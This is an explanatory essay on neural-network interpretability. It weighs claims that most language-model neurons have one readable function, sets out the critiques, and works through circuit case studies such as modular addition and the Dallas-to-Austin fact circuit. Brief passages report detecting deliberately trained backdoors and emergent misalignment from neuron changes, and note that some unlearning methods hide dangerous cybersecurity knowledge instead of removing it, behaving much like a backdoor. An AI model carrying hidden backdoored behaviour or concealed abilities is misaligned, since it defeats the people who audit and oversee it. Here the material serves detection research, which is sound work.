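Researchers then relied heavily on feature visualisation. A program starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. The final image is supposed to show what the neuron detects. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, by the Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), says these images were misleading because the network had learned from so many photographs of cats and dogs. The program could raise the activation by adding whiskers or fur, so the neuron looked like an animal detector.

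Cammarata's team changed the method so that the program followed the patterns of activation that real photographs produce, and they also looked for images that lower the neuron's total as far as possible. They found that pointed V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, raise the total, while round shapes such as balls and wheels lower it. On this reading, the neuron detects a shape that a cat's face and the front of a car can share, rather than cats or cars themselves.

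The new reading is better because it makes predictions. Someone who thought the neuron responded to cats and cars would not have expected it to respond to a fireboat. But people can usually find something that two objects have in common, so the reading needs testing on images that were not used to form it. If the reading is right, a paper cone should activate the neuron, and a round-faced cat should activate it much less.

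*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata writes that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. His team has now traced the signals through these neurons and switched off parts of the circuit. 高 reports that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera. The signal from a car passes through them to the parts of the network that classify cars and to those that classify dogs.

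Better tools are only part of the explanation. Cammarata says that the original design still produces messy late layers when he retrains it. When he added standard improvements developed since then, without changing the model's size or training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. So at least in this model, much of the confusion came from a design that modern networks no longer use.

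Cammarata also tried to force superposition by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and training the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, including one that covered curves and loops, which had taken ten separate neurons in the full-sized layer. This is a severe test, but the layer may have been easy to compress, because early layers deal with curves and circles, which have enough in common for a network to merge them sensibly. The toy networks that showed superposition had to store features with nothing in common. The improved model provides more persuasive evidence, since he trained it at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 and found it broadly readable at all of them.

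### What counts as one job

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles, not neurons. In Llama-type models and many other recent ones, the two weighted sums that each neuron multiplies are called the gate and the up value:

n = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + exp(−z))

SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU. If the gate is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the up value is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the activation is close to zero for either up value. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in two directions, positive and negative, called its poles. The two poles can respond to quite different texts, so a neuron with one clear meaning at each pole would look like a confusing mixture to anyone who looked at both poles together.

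In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on how weak an activation the researcher includes. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly to stories about other voyages and texts about steam engines. A researcher who examines only the strongest activations will call this a *Titanic* neuron, while one who includes the weaker ones might list several functions. Cammarata also found that some of the neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word *boat*. His tool had missed the connection because it used only the text before each activation. He warns against taking any single score too seriously, and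 says he kept the score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then the word *diy*, and later the phrase *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*. To someone who didn't know this history, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated uses.

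But the training history makes the mixture less surprising without making the neuron much simpler. Someone who wants to predict its activation still has to know about both *iy* and *do it yourself*, and couldn't have guessed the second from the first. A chain of reasonable steps can also lead almost anywhere. In 高's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to round objects, then to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. If that counts as one connected job, almost any mixture probably would too. Cammarata disputes that the grouping is arbitrary. The training history is the right evidence for that question, which is separate from how short a description of the neuron can be.

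### Silencing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up Cammarata's essay with more systematic experiments on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors. In this mixture-of-experts model, most of the neurons in each MLP layer are divided into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called the router selects a few experts, and the others stay inactive.

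For every token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. If the loss started at 2.0, it rose by 0.058, and the probability of the correct token fell by about 6% on average.

This is strong evidence that the weak activations contribute little to ordinary predictions, though they may still contribute a lot to a few. The average would be the same if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the hundredth became 330 times less likely. Anyone studying a rare behaviour would want to know how evenly the effect is spread across tokens.

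Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different roles a neuron has. For each occasion when a neuron was strongly active, they traced which earlier parts of the network had driven the activation and which later parts used the result, then grouped similar occasions into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by connections is better than judging whether two texts look related, because it depends on what the network does with the activation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

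They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. A language model that received only a description had to do three things with it:

- Detection: predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages.
- Simulation: predict the neuron's activation token by token where it is strongly active. The researchers could then see how much of the damage from switching the neuron off these predicted values repaired. They repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way.
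- Writing: produce new text that activates the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the least impressive of these. Random passages are mostly about other subjects, so a description that gives only the right subject is enough to tell them apart. It would be much harder to distinguish passages about Colorado that activate the neuron from those that don't. Even 95% accuracy would be poor in normal use if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the model is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, the model would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones but also 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers would be right.

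The writing test is more convincing. If a description only listed passages that researchers had already found, a model probably couldn't use it to write one that activates the neuron more strongly than all of them. The simulation test is the most relevant to explaining behaviour, because behaviour depends on how strong the activation is and on what the rest of the network does with it. But the test covers only strong activations.

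### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts can still have the same effect on a model's output each time. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 that is active for both a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron raises the score of the token *John*. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention *John*.

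This is possible because each neuron has one fixed output vector. The context affects only how much of the vector the neuron adds, and whether it adds the vector or its opposite. (The *John* neuron adds the opposite.) A researcher can therefore try to interpret one vector instead of summarising thousands of texts.

Shone and Dunlap did this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that shows how a small change in each input of a calculation affects each output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to provide a general way of translating a vector inside the model into concepts. They also warn that some positions give very noisy values that distort the average, and have built a more reliable version. Readings from the lens are therefore good clues to what a neuron adds, but not definitive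 translations.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. If the meaning differed in every layer, a researcher describing a whole model would have to interpret each neuron's output separately for every later layer that uses it.

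The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. The *John* neuron easily passes Shone and Dunlap's test because it adds one concept at a time, but by a test based on its inputs, it has two unrelated jobs. A programmer might compare it to a subroutine that many parts of a program call for different reasons. We could know exactly what such a neuron does without knowing when it will do it, and we need to know both to predict the model's behaviour.

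Shone and Dunlap also studied how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stored it. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For a question about the capital of France, one might expect neurons for France, cities and Paris.

This helps to explain how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without superposition. A thousand neurons form more than eight trillion different groups of five, so a few neurons with general meanings can together represent a very specific fact, and each can take part in many others. That fits Linsefors's prediction that MLP neurons don't use superposition. Spreading a fact across a group also makes switching off one neuron a poor way to find out what it contributes, since the rest of the group may be enough to produce the right answer.

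### Detecting and steering with single neurons

If descriptions of neurons are accurate, they should be useful to people who have never examined the neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this on several safety problems. They had a Claude agent or a simple search program choose neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activated them most and their J-lens readings. This involved no training on labelled examples.

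The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Both results suggest that the neurons' descriptions are accurate. A neuron described as responding to weapons would have detected them poorly if it responded to something else, and a classifier can combine evidence that no single neuron contains.

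Shone and Dunlap also used neurons for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what the model writes. The vectors that neurons normally add worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. This result supports the J-lens readings, because steering changes the output and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about which texts are related.

Much cruder steering can also have large effects. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when it is pushed along the output vector of each of its 442,368 MLP neurons, once along the vector and once in the opposite direction. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Steering with one neuron in layer 7 produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus."

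That evidence is too weak to call this a smallpox neuron. The pushes were between 0.5 and 1.25 times the usual length of the whole residual stream vector, which is presumably far more than one neuron ever adds. We would also need equally strong pushes in random directions to find out how many strange replies come from the neurons and how many come from the strength of the pushes. Rounding errors also affected the replies. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the batch changed, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted across three different batch layouts.

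Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used the differences to help an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into the model, including backdoors and emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that a model picks up from narrow training). They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had. If that holds generally, a catalogue of one model's neurons would remain useful for the many versions that companies build from it.

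Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and some worked much like a backdoor. An outside test would show only that the model had started getting the questions wrong, but by looking at the neurons, they could see how this happened. This is one of the better examples of what descriptions of neurons can add to ordinary testing.

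### Larger models and harder texts

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

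Hilton and Cammarata can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that someone can reasonably describe. Hilton uses ARC's stricter standard, by which even ARC's own 432-parameter network remains mostly unexplained.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026), a group critical of Goodfire's case, pointed out that the 92.2% figure comes from a single model. The group tested part of that case on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring what share of its neurons each model had to keep on every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), this share fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

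The number of neurons still went up, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The other families followed the same pattern, though much less steeply:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
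| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For anyone who hopes to understand a model by reading descriptions of its neurons, the number of neurons the model uses matters more than the share. The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token, and a person reading one description per second would need more than three days to read all of their descriptions.

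That comparison is somewhat unfair to Goodfire, because the loss depends on everything the model needs to predict text well, and a researcher usually wants to explain only one behaviour. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled one behaviour with about 100 neurons.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's number looks smaller than it should. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, or 7.8%. But the model also has a shared expert, which is active for every token, and they left all of it switched on. Counting those neurons too, they kept about 18%. If we rank all the active neurons together and keep only the strongest, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. It is still a minority, so the correction weakens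 Goodfire's claim without overturning it.

The group also found, perhaps more importantly, that much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in two mixture-of-experts models came from how tokens were sorted before reaching them. In these models, a neuron's strongest activations tend to fall on only a few different tokens, which makes it look very selective. But the router has already sorted the tokens, so the neuron never receives most of them. When the group replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

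A single neuron in a small dense model can respond to several different kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting neurons into simpler subunits, gives three examples from the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Splitting them produced subunits that respond to narrower kinds of text, such as sports scores and cell biology. Three examples are too few to show how common such neurons are, and a larger model might have enough capacity to separate these subjects.

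The third neuron responds to two kinds of text that seem unrelated, yet its description received an automated score of 0.93, higher than the scores for the other two neurons. A high automated score is therefore not good evidence that a neuron has only one function.

The choice of texts may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers should test descriptions on unusual text because interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected. Suggested texts include random strings of words, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt.

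The same post proposes testing an explanation by whether it lets us predict the model's behaviour better than we could by reading the prompt. Many descriptions of neurons would probably fail this test. If a passage is about Colorado, we learn little from finding that the Colorado neuron is active. A neuron is much more useful when we can learn something from its activity that isn't in the text, as with the knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten.

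Independent human ratings would help to settle how many neurons have a single function, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%. Ideally, raters would see neurons, autoencoder features and random directions mixed together, without knowing which was which. Bricken and colleagues' scores of 0 and 12 are informative because neurons and features were rated on the same scale. A figure of 90% without a comparison is harder to interpret, since a generous rater might find a theme in almost any collection of texts.

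### From descriptions to behaviour

Even if Goodfire turns out to be right and researchers obtain an accurate description of every neuron in a language model, they still wouldn't have explained why the model refuses one request and answers another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team is to break a model into understandable components and describe how they interact to support behaviour. Most of the measurements from 2026 concern the components rather than their interactions.

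Even in network A, which has only two hidden neurons, correct descriptions of each neuron don't determine what the network computes. We could describe the first neuron as counting the inputs that are on and raising the output, and the second as detecting when both inputs are on and lowering the output. Both descriptions stay correct if we change the output weight of −2 to −1, but the network then no longer computes XOR. Adding the exact numbers would distinguish the two versions, but we would then just be copying out the weights we already had.

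In a large model, small errors in the descriptions can also affect the result. For example, a model might have 1,000 neurons that each add 0.050 to the score for refusing a request and another 1,000 that each subtract 0.049. The total is 50 − 49 = 1, which is positive, so the model refuses. If our estimate for each neuron is off by about 27% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by only about 0.6. We would then predict the refusal correctly about 95% of the time. But if we overestimate every neuron in the second group by just 3%, we get 50 − 50.5 = −0.5 and wrongly predict that the model won't refuse. If a single language model wrote all the descriptions, they could easily share such a bias, and testing them one neuron at a time might never reveal it.

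Another difficulty is that a description of a neuron in a later layer may already contain the behaviour we want to explain. For example, a neuron near the end of a model might be active just before refusals and raise the score of *sorry*. That would be a good description, and a company could use the neuron to monitor the model, but the description would not explain how earlier layers detected that the request was dangerous, or why they miss a slightly different wording. Attention heads may do much of this detection by moving information between tokens, and a catalogue of MLP neurons omits them.

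Tigges and colleagues, in their work on modes, and Shone and Dunlap, in their studies of facts, traced some of these connections. Doing this for a whole model is much harder, partly because of the strong but useless connections that Turner and colleagues studied. Someone comparing the descriptions with the weights could easily mistake one of these for part of the mechanism. To find out which connections produce a behaviour, researchers have to follow the activations on particular inputs, then change those activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

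## Case studies of circuits: from neurons to a behaviour

In one small transformer, researchers have followed a behaviour nearly all the way from input to output. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how the network does modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Clocks do the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

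The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and gets nearly all the others right, so it can't just have memorised the answers.

### Addition by rotation

One way to add two numbers on a clock is to treat each as an angle and turn through one, then the other. The network does this on five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency k, adding 1 means turning through k/113 of the full circle.

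For 100 + 50, the calculation on the first circle goes as follows:

1. The network looks up a vector for each number, which contains the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 100 is at 140.2°, with a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640. The number 50 is at 70.1°, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using two formulas from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total angle is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.86. The sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.50.
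3. For each possible answer, the output weights multiply the two cosines (the total's and the answer's), multiply the two sines, and add the results. This gives the cosine of the angle between the total and the answer, which is 1 if they match exactly.

The answer 37 is at exactly the right angle and scores 1. But eight steps on this circle come to almost one full turn, so the answer 45 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. The network separates them by adding up the scores from all five circles. If each circle counts equally, the totals are far apart:

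| Frequency | Answer 37 (correct) | Answer 38 | Answer 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

### How the researchers checked it

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with Fourier analysis, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the vectors for the 113 numbers, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

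If the explanation is right, the network's logits should be a sum of five cosines. The network produces 113 logits for each pair of inputs, or more than 1.4 million in all. A formula with five adjustable numbers accounted for 95% of their variation.

The researchers then replaced parts of the network with the formulas that the explanation predicts. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula with only one frequency. Replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by 3%. When the researchers kept only the terms that the algorithm needs, the loss fell by 77%, so the discarded terms were mostly noise.

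These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the network's loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with. The removal experiments are better evidence. The algorithm needs one cosine and one sine for each of its five frequencies, or ten quantities in total. Removing those ten from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by guessing.

### Angles instead of neurons

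This explanation is about angles, but no single neuron represents an angle. Forty-four neurons respond mainly to frequency 14, and the next step uses weighted sums of their activations. Each neuron's activation oscillates as either input changes, so the inputs that activate it most would look like an odd collection of pairs. Someone could accurately list these pairs for all 512 neurons without noticing that the network adds.

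The ten cosines and sines are summary variables that predict the network's answers without reference to individual neurons. That makes the network a good example of emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. It also fits Anderson's version, since the explanation needs a concept that doesn't apply to single neurons.

The angles are also useful because they carry over to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues' networks used from three to eight frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that in a simpler kind of network, the random starting weights determine which frequencies the neurons adopt. A description of one network's neurons would therefore be wrong for another network, even if both add by rotation.

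But researchers have to pick the right variables. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order when they looked for circles in networks that multiply. In that order, they found every possible frequency mixed together, which suggested that multiplication works in a way that is harder to interpret.

Multiplication modulo 7 shows why the order matters. The powers of 3, starting from 3 to the power 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, which also happen to be 4 and 5, and subtract 6 from the total because the list repeats every six steps. This gives 3, and 3 to the power 3 is 6 modulo 7, the same as 20 − 14. Multiplication is therefore addition on a clock whose numbers are in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. When the numbers were put in this kind of order, the multiplying networks also turned out to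 use a few clean frequencies.

Researchers explained the multiplying networks by choosing different variables, without any change to the weights. This should make us slower to call a network unexplainable. But mathematicians have known this trick for centuries, so the researchers had candidate variables to try. Unfortunately, nobody has a similar list for refusing a request.

### The clock and the pizza

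A correct explanation of one network may be false for another that gives the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers to add modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, used the clock algorithm. The second, whose attention heads gave every token the same weight, also placed the numbers on circles but added them in a different way.

The clock algorithm has to multiply a value that depends on one input by a value that depends on the other. Attention makes this easy, because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. The second network's algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons are better suited to computing than products, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

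We can see how this works on a clock face. The network averages the two inputs' vectors, which gives the point halfway between them. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is in the direction of 3, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 11 is in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

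The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. The formulas for the two algorithms show the same problem. If A, B and C are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the scores are

clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

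The extra factor is 1 if the inputs are in the same place and 0 if they are opposite, so in a pizza network the score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are.

Both networks are perfectly accurate, so their answers can't show which algorithm each one uses. Zhong and colleagues had to look for other differences:

| Test | Standard network | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
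| How little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between inputs (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| How similar the effects of small changes to the two inputs' vectors are | 33% | 99% |

The second test works because a pizza network adds the two vectors first, so a small change to either has the same effect. Zhong and colleagues also cut the second network down to one circle and compared its scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation. The clock formula accounted for 75%, which might have seemed a good fit if it had been the only formula tested.

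They then trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and normal. As they raised the amount of attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

Most of the networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The threshold for counting as a circle was strict, so some of the others may have been close. The rest used lines or more complicated curves. Few tasks are better understood than addition, but Zhong and colleagues still left the detailed study of these arrangements for later.

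### Tracing a fact through a language model

Nanda and colleagues understood addition, so they could look for its mathematics in the weights. Researchers who study language models rarely know what to look for and usually start with a single prompt.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how a model's features lead to its answer. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLP layers. They then fix the attention weights at their values on a chosen prompt and treat the remaining steps as linear. This lets them split each feature's activation into contributions from earlier features. The graph shows the most important features, with arrows for the largest contributions.

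In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer, Austin. The model had apparently identified the state as an intermediate step, even though it never wrote the word *Texas*.

The graphs leave out a good deal of the model's computation. The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so every graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information moved from the word *Dallas* to the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head moved it there. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

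Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama-3.1-8B using its ordinary neurons, so they needed no transcoder and avoided the errors one introduces. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. In a nonlinear network, these scores don't add up to the output, so the researchers held some quantities fixed, including the attention weights. They also halved the credit wherever two values are multiplied together. For example, a neuron with a gate of 3 and an up value of 2 has an activation of about 5.7. The usual calculation would credit each factor with the full 5.7, or 11.4 in total, and halving brings the total back to 5.7.

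They first tried the method on grammar. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer *like* to *likes*, and the gap between the two logits measures how strongly it does. A good circuit has to pass two tests:

- Faithfulness: if we fix every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, the gap should stay the same.
- Completeness: if we fix the neurons inside the circuit instead, the gap should disappear.

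In a model with more than 450,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. The count treats the same neuron at two words as two neurons. Circuits had looked about 100 times larger in earlier studies because those studies used the vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream, rather than the neurons' activations.

The figure of a hundred neurons still understates the circuit's complexity. It excludes the attention heads, which kept working normally throughout the tests. The circuit also has many more connections than neurons. In a separate test that began with 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues found that keeping 80% of the behaviour required about 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to read as a wiring diagram.

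### What the Texas circuit explains

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores. They sorted 23 of these, which had especially meaningful descriptions, into six groups labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories Anthropic had found in a different model with a different method, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder.

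To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer as they expected. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. For most of them, changing that neuron alone could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that the neuron has the same role across many prompts.

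The labels are only approximate, though. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in *un*. The researchers also chose a separate factor for each group, which gave them some freedom to find the effect they wanted. The account leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they recommend better ways to group and describe them.

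The clock explanation covers every sum the network can do, whereas the Texas circuit identifies only the steps leading to one answer. It shows that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and we can check this by blocking that step. But it doesn't show how the neurons get from Dallas to Texas, or which city the model would get wrong.

### Parts that cover for one another

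In many of these experiments, researchers switch off part of a network and look for a change, but networks can compensate for the missing part, which is called self-repair. In GPT-2, for example, when researchers switch off the attention heads that usually supply a name, some other heads that normally contribute little supply it instead.

Switching off a neuron can fail to reveal what it does if a later neuron compensates. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score for *Austin*, and a later neuron adds ReLU(3 − s), where s is the score so far. Normally s is 3, so the second neuron adds 0. If we switch off the first neuron, s is 0, the second neuron adds 3, and the final score doesn't change. We would conclude that the first neuron does nothing, when in fact it normally produces the entire score. Switching off only the second neuron wouldn't change the score either.

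We can avoid this by holding the second neuron at its normal value, zero, while we switch off the first. The score then drops from 3 to 0, so the first neuron's direct effect is 3. Arora and colleagues faced a similar choice when they measured connections between neurons, and they got better circuits when they counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another than when they included the routes through neurons in between.

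But keeping all the other neurons fixed puts the network into a combination of activations that might never occur on a real input, and the more neurons we fix, the less the experiment resembles normal operation. Fixing them also hides the backup, which someone would need to know about before trying to remove a dangerous ability.

The pizza network has a simpler kind of redundancy. It makes mistakes on numbers that are opposite each other on a circle, so it uses several circles on which different pairs are opposite. Each of its three main circles also has a partner that places nearly opposite numbers close together. The network gets 33% of sums right with only one circle, 91% with the three main circles, and 100% with all six. Removing half of the circles therefore lowers accuracy by nine percentage points, which makes each circle look much less important than it is.

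### More than one circuit

Where parts overlap like this, several different circuits may pass the same test, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny XOR network. The same ambiguity seems to arise in language models. Arora and colleagues built some circuits for the grammar task from neurons and others from sparse autoencoder features. The two kinds were about equally small and did about equally well on the tests. They may be two descriptions of one mechanism, as with the addition network, which we can describe in terms of neurons or angles. We can't use faithfulness scores to determine whether they are, because both kinds of circuit score highly.

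Zhong and colleagues had a better way to choose between explanations: they worked out where the clock and pizza algorithms disagreed, and measured that. For a language model, researchers could look for a prompt on which two proposed circuits would give different answers, or an activation that should change if one circuit is right and stay the same if the other is. This is ordinary scientific practice, but it requires two explicit hypotheses, and most circuit studies have only one.

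### Networks with simpler wiring

Another option is to train networks that are easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced nearly all of a network's weights to be zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need. For simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that ends a piece of text in a computer program, the remaining circuit was small enough for a person to follow.

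For a network of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits easier to read but the network less capable. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial models have. GPUs are also designed to process full tables of numbers, so zeros scattered through the weights do little to speed up computation.

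Even if sparse networks took less compute to train, analysing one would explain that network and not the chatbot people use. The clock and pizza algorithms show that two networks with the same ability can have different mechanisms. Sparse networks might still suggest what to look for in ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues see another reason for hope, suggesting that ordinary models may be getting sparser anyway, partly because of mixture-of-experts designs.

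### Putting activations into words

Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and other work is more urgent. Newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and the team has to investigate cases in which models have done harm.

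Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda wrote with six colleagues in December 2025, describes a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Nanda had himself reverse-engineered the addition network. Cammarata, however, thinks the prospects for studying networks through their own neurons are better than they have been for years.

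According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. One tool for this is the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved it by dividing activations into clusters and fitting the lens to each cluster separately, which lets them discard the clusters that give poor readings. These changes make the lens better at finding intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as *Texas* in the Dallas question.

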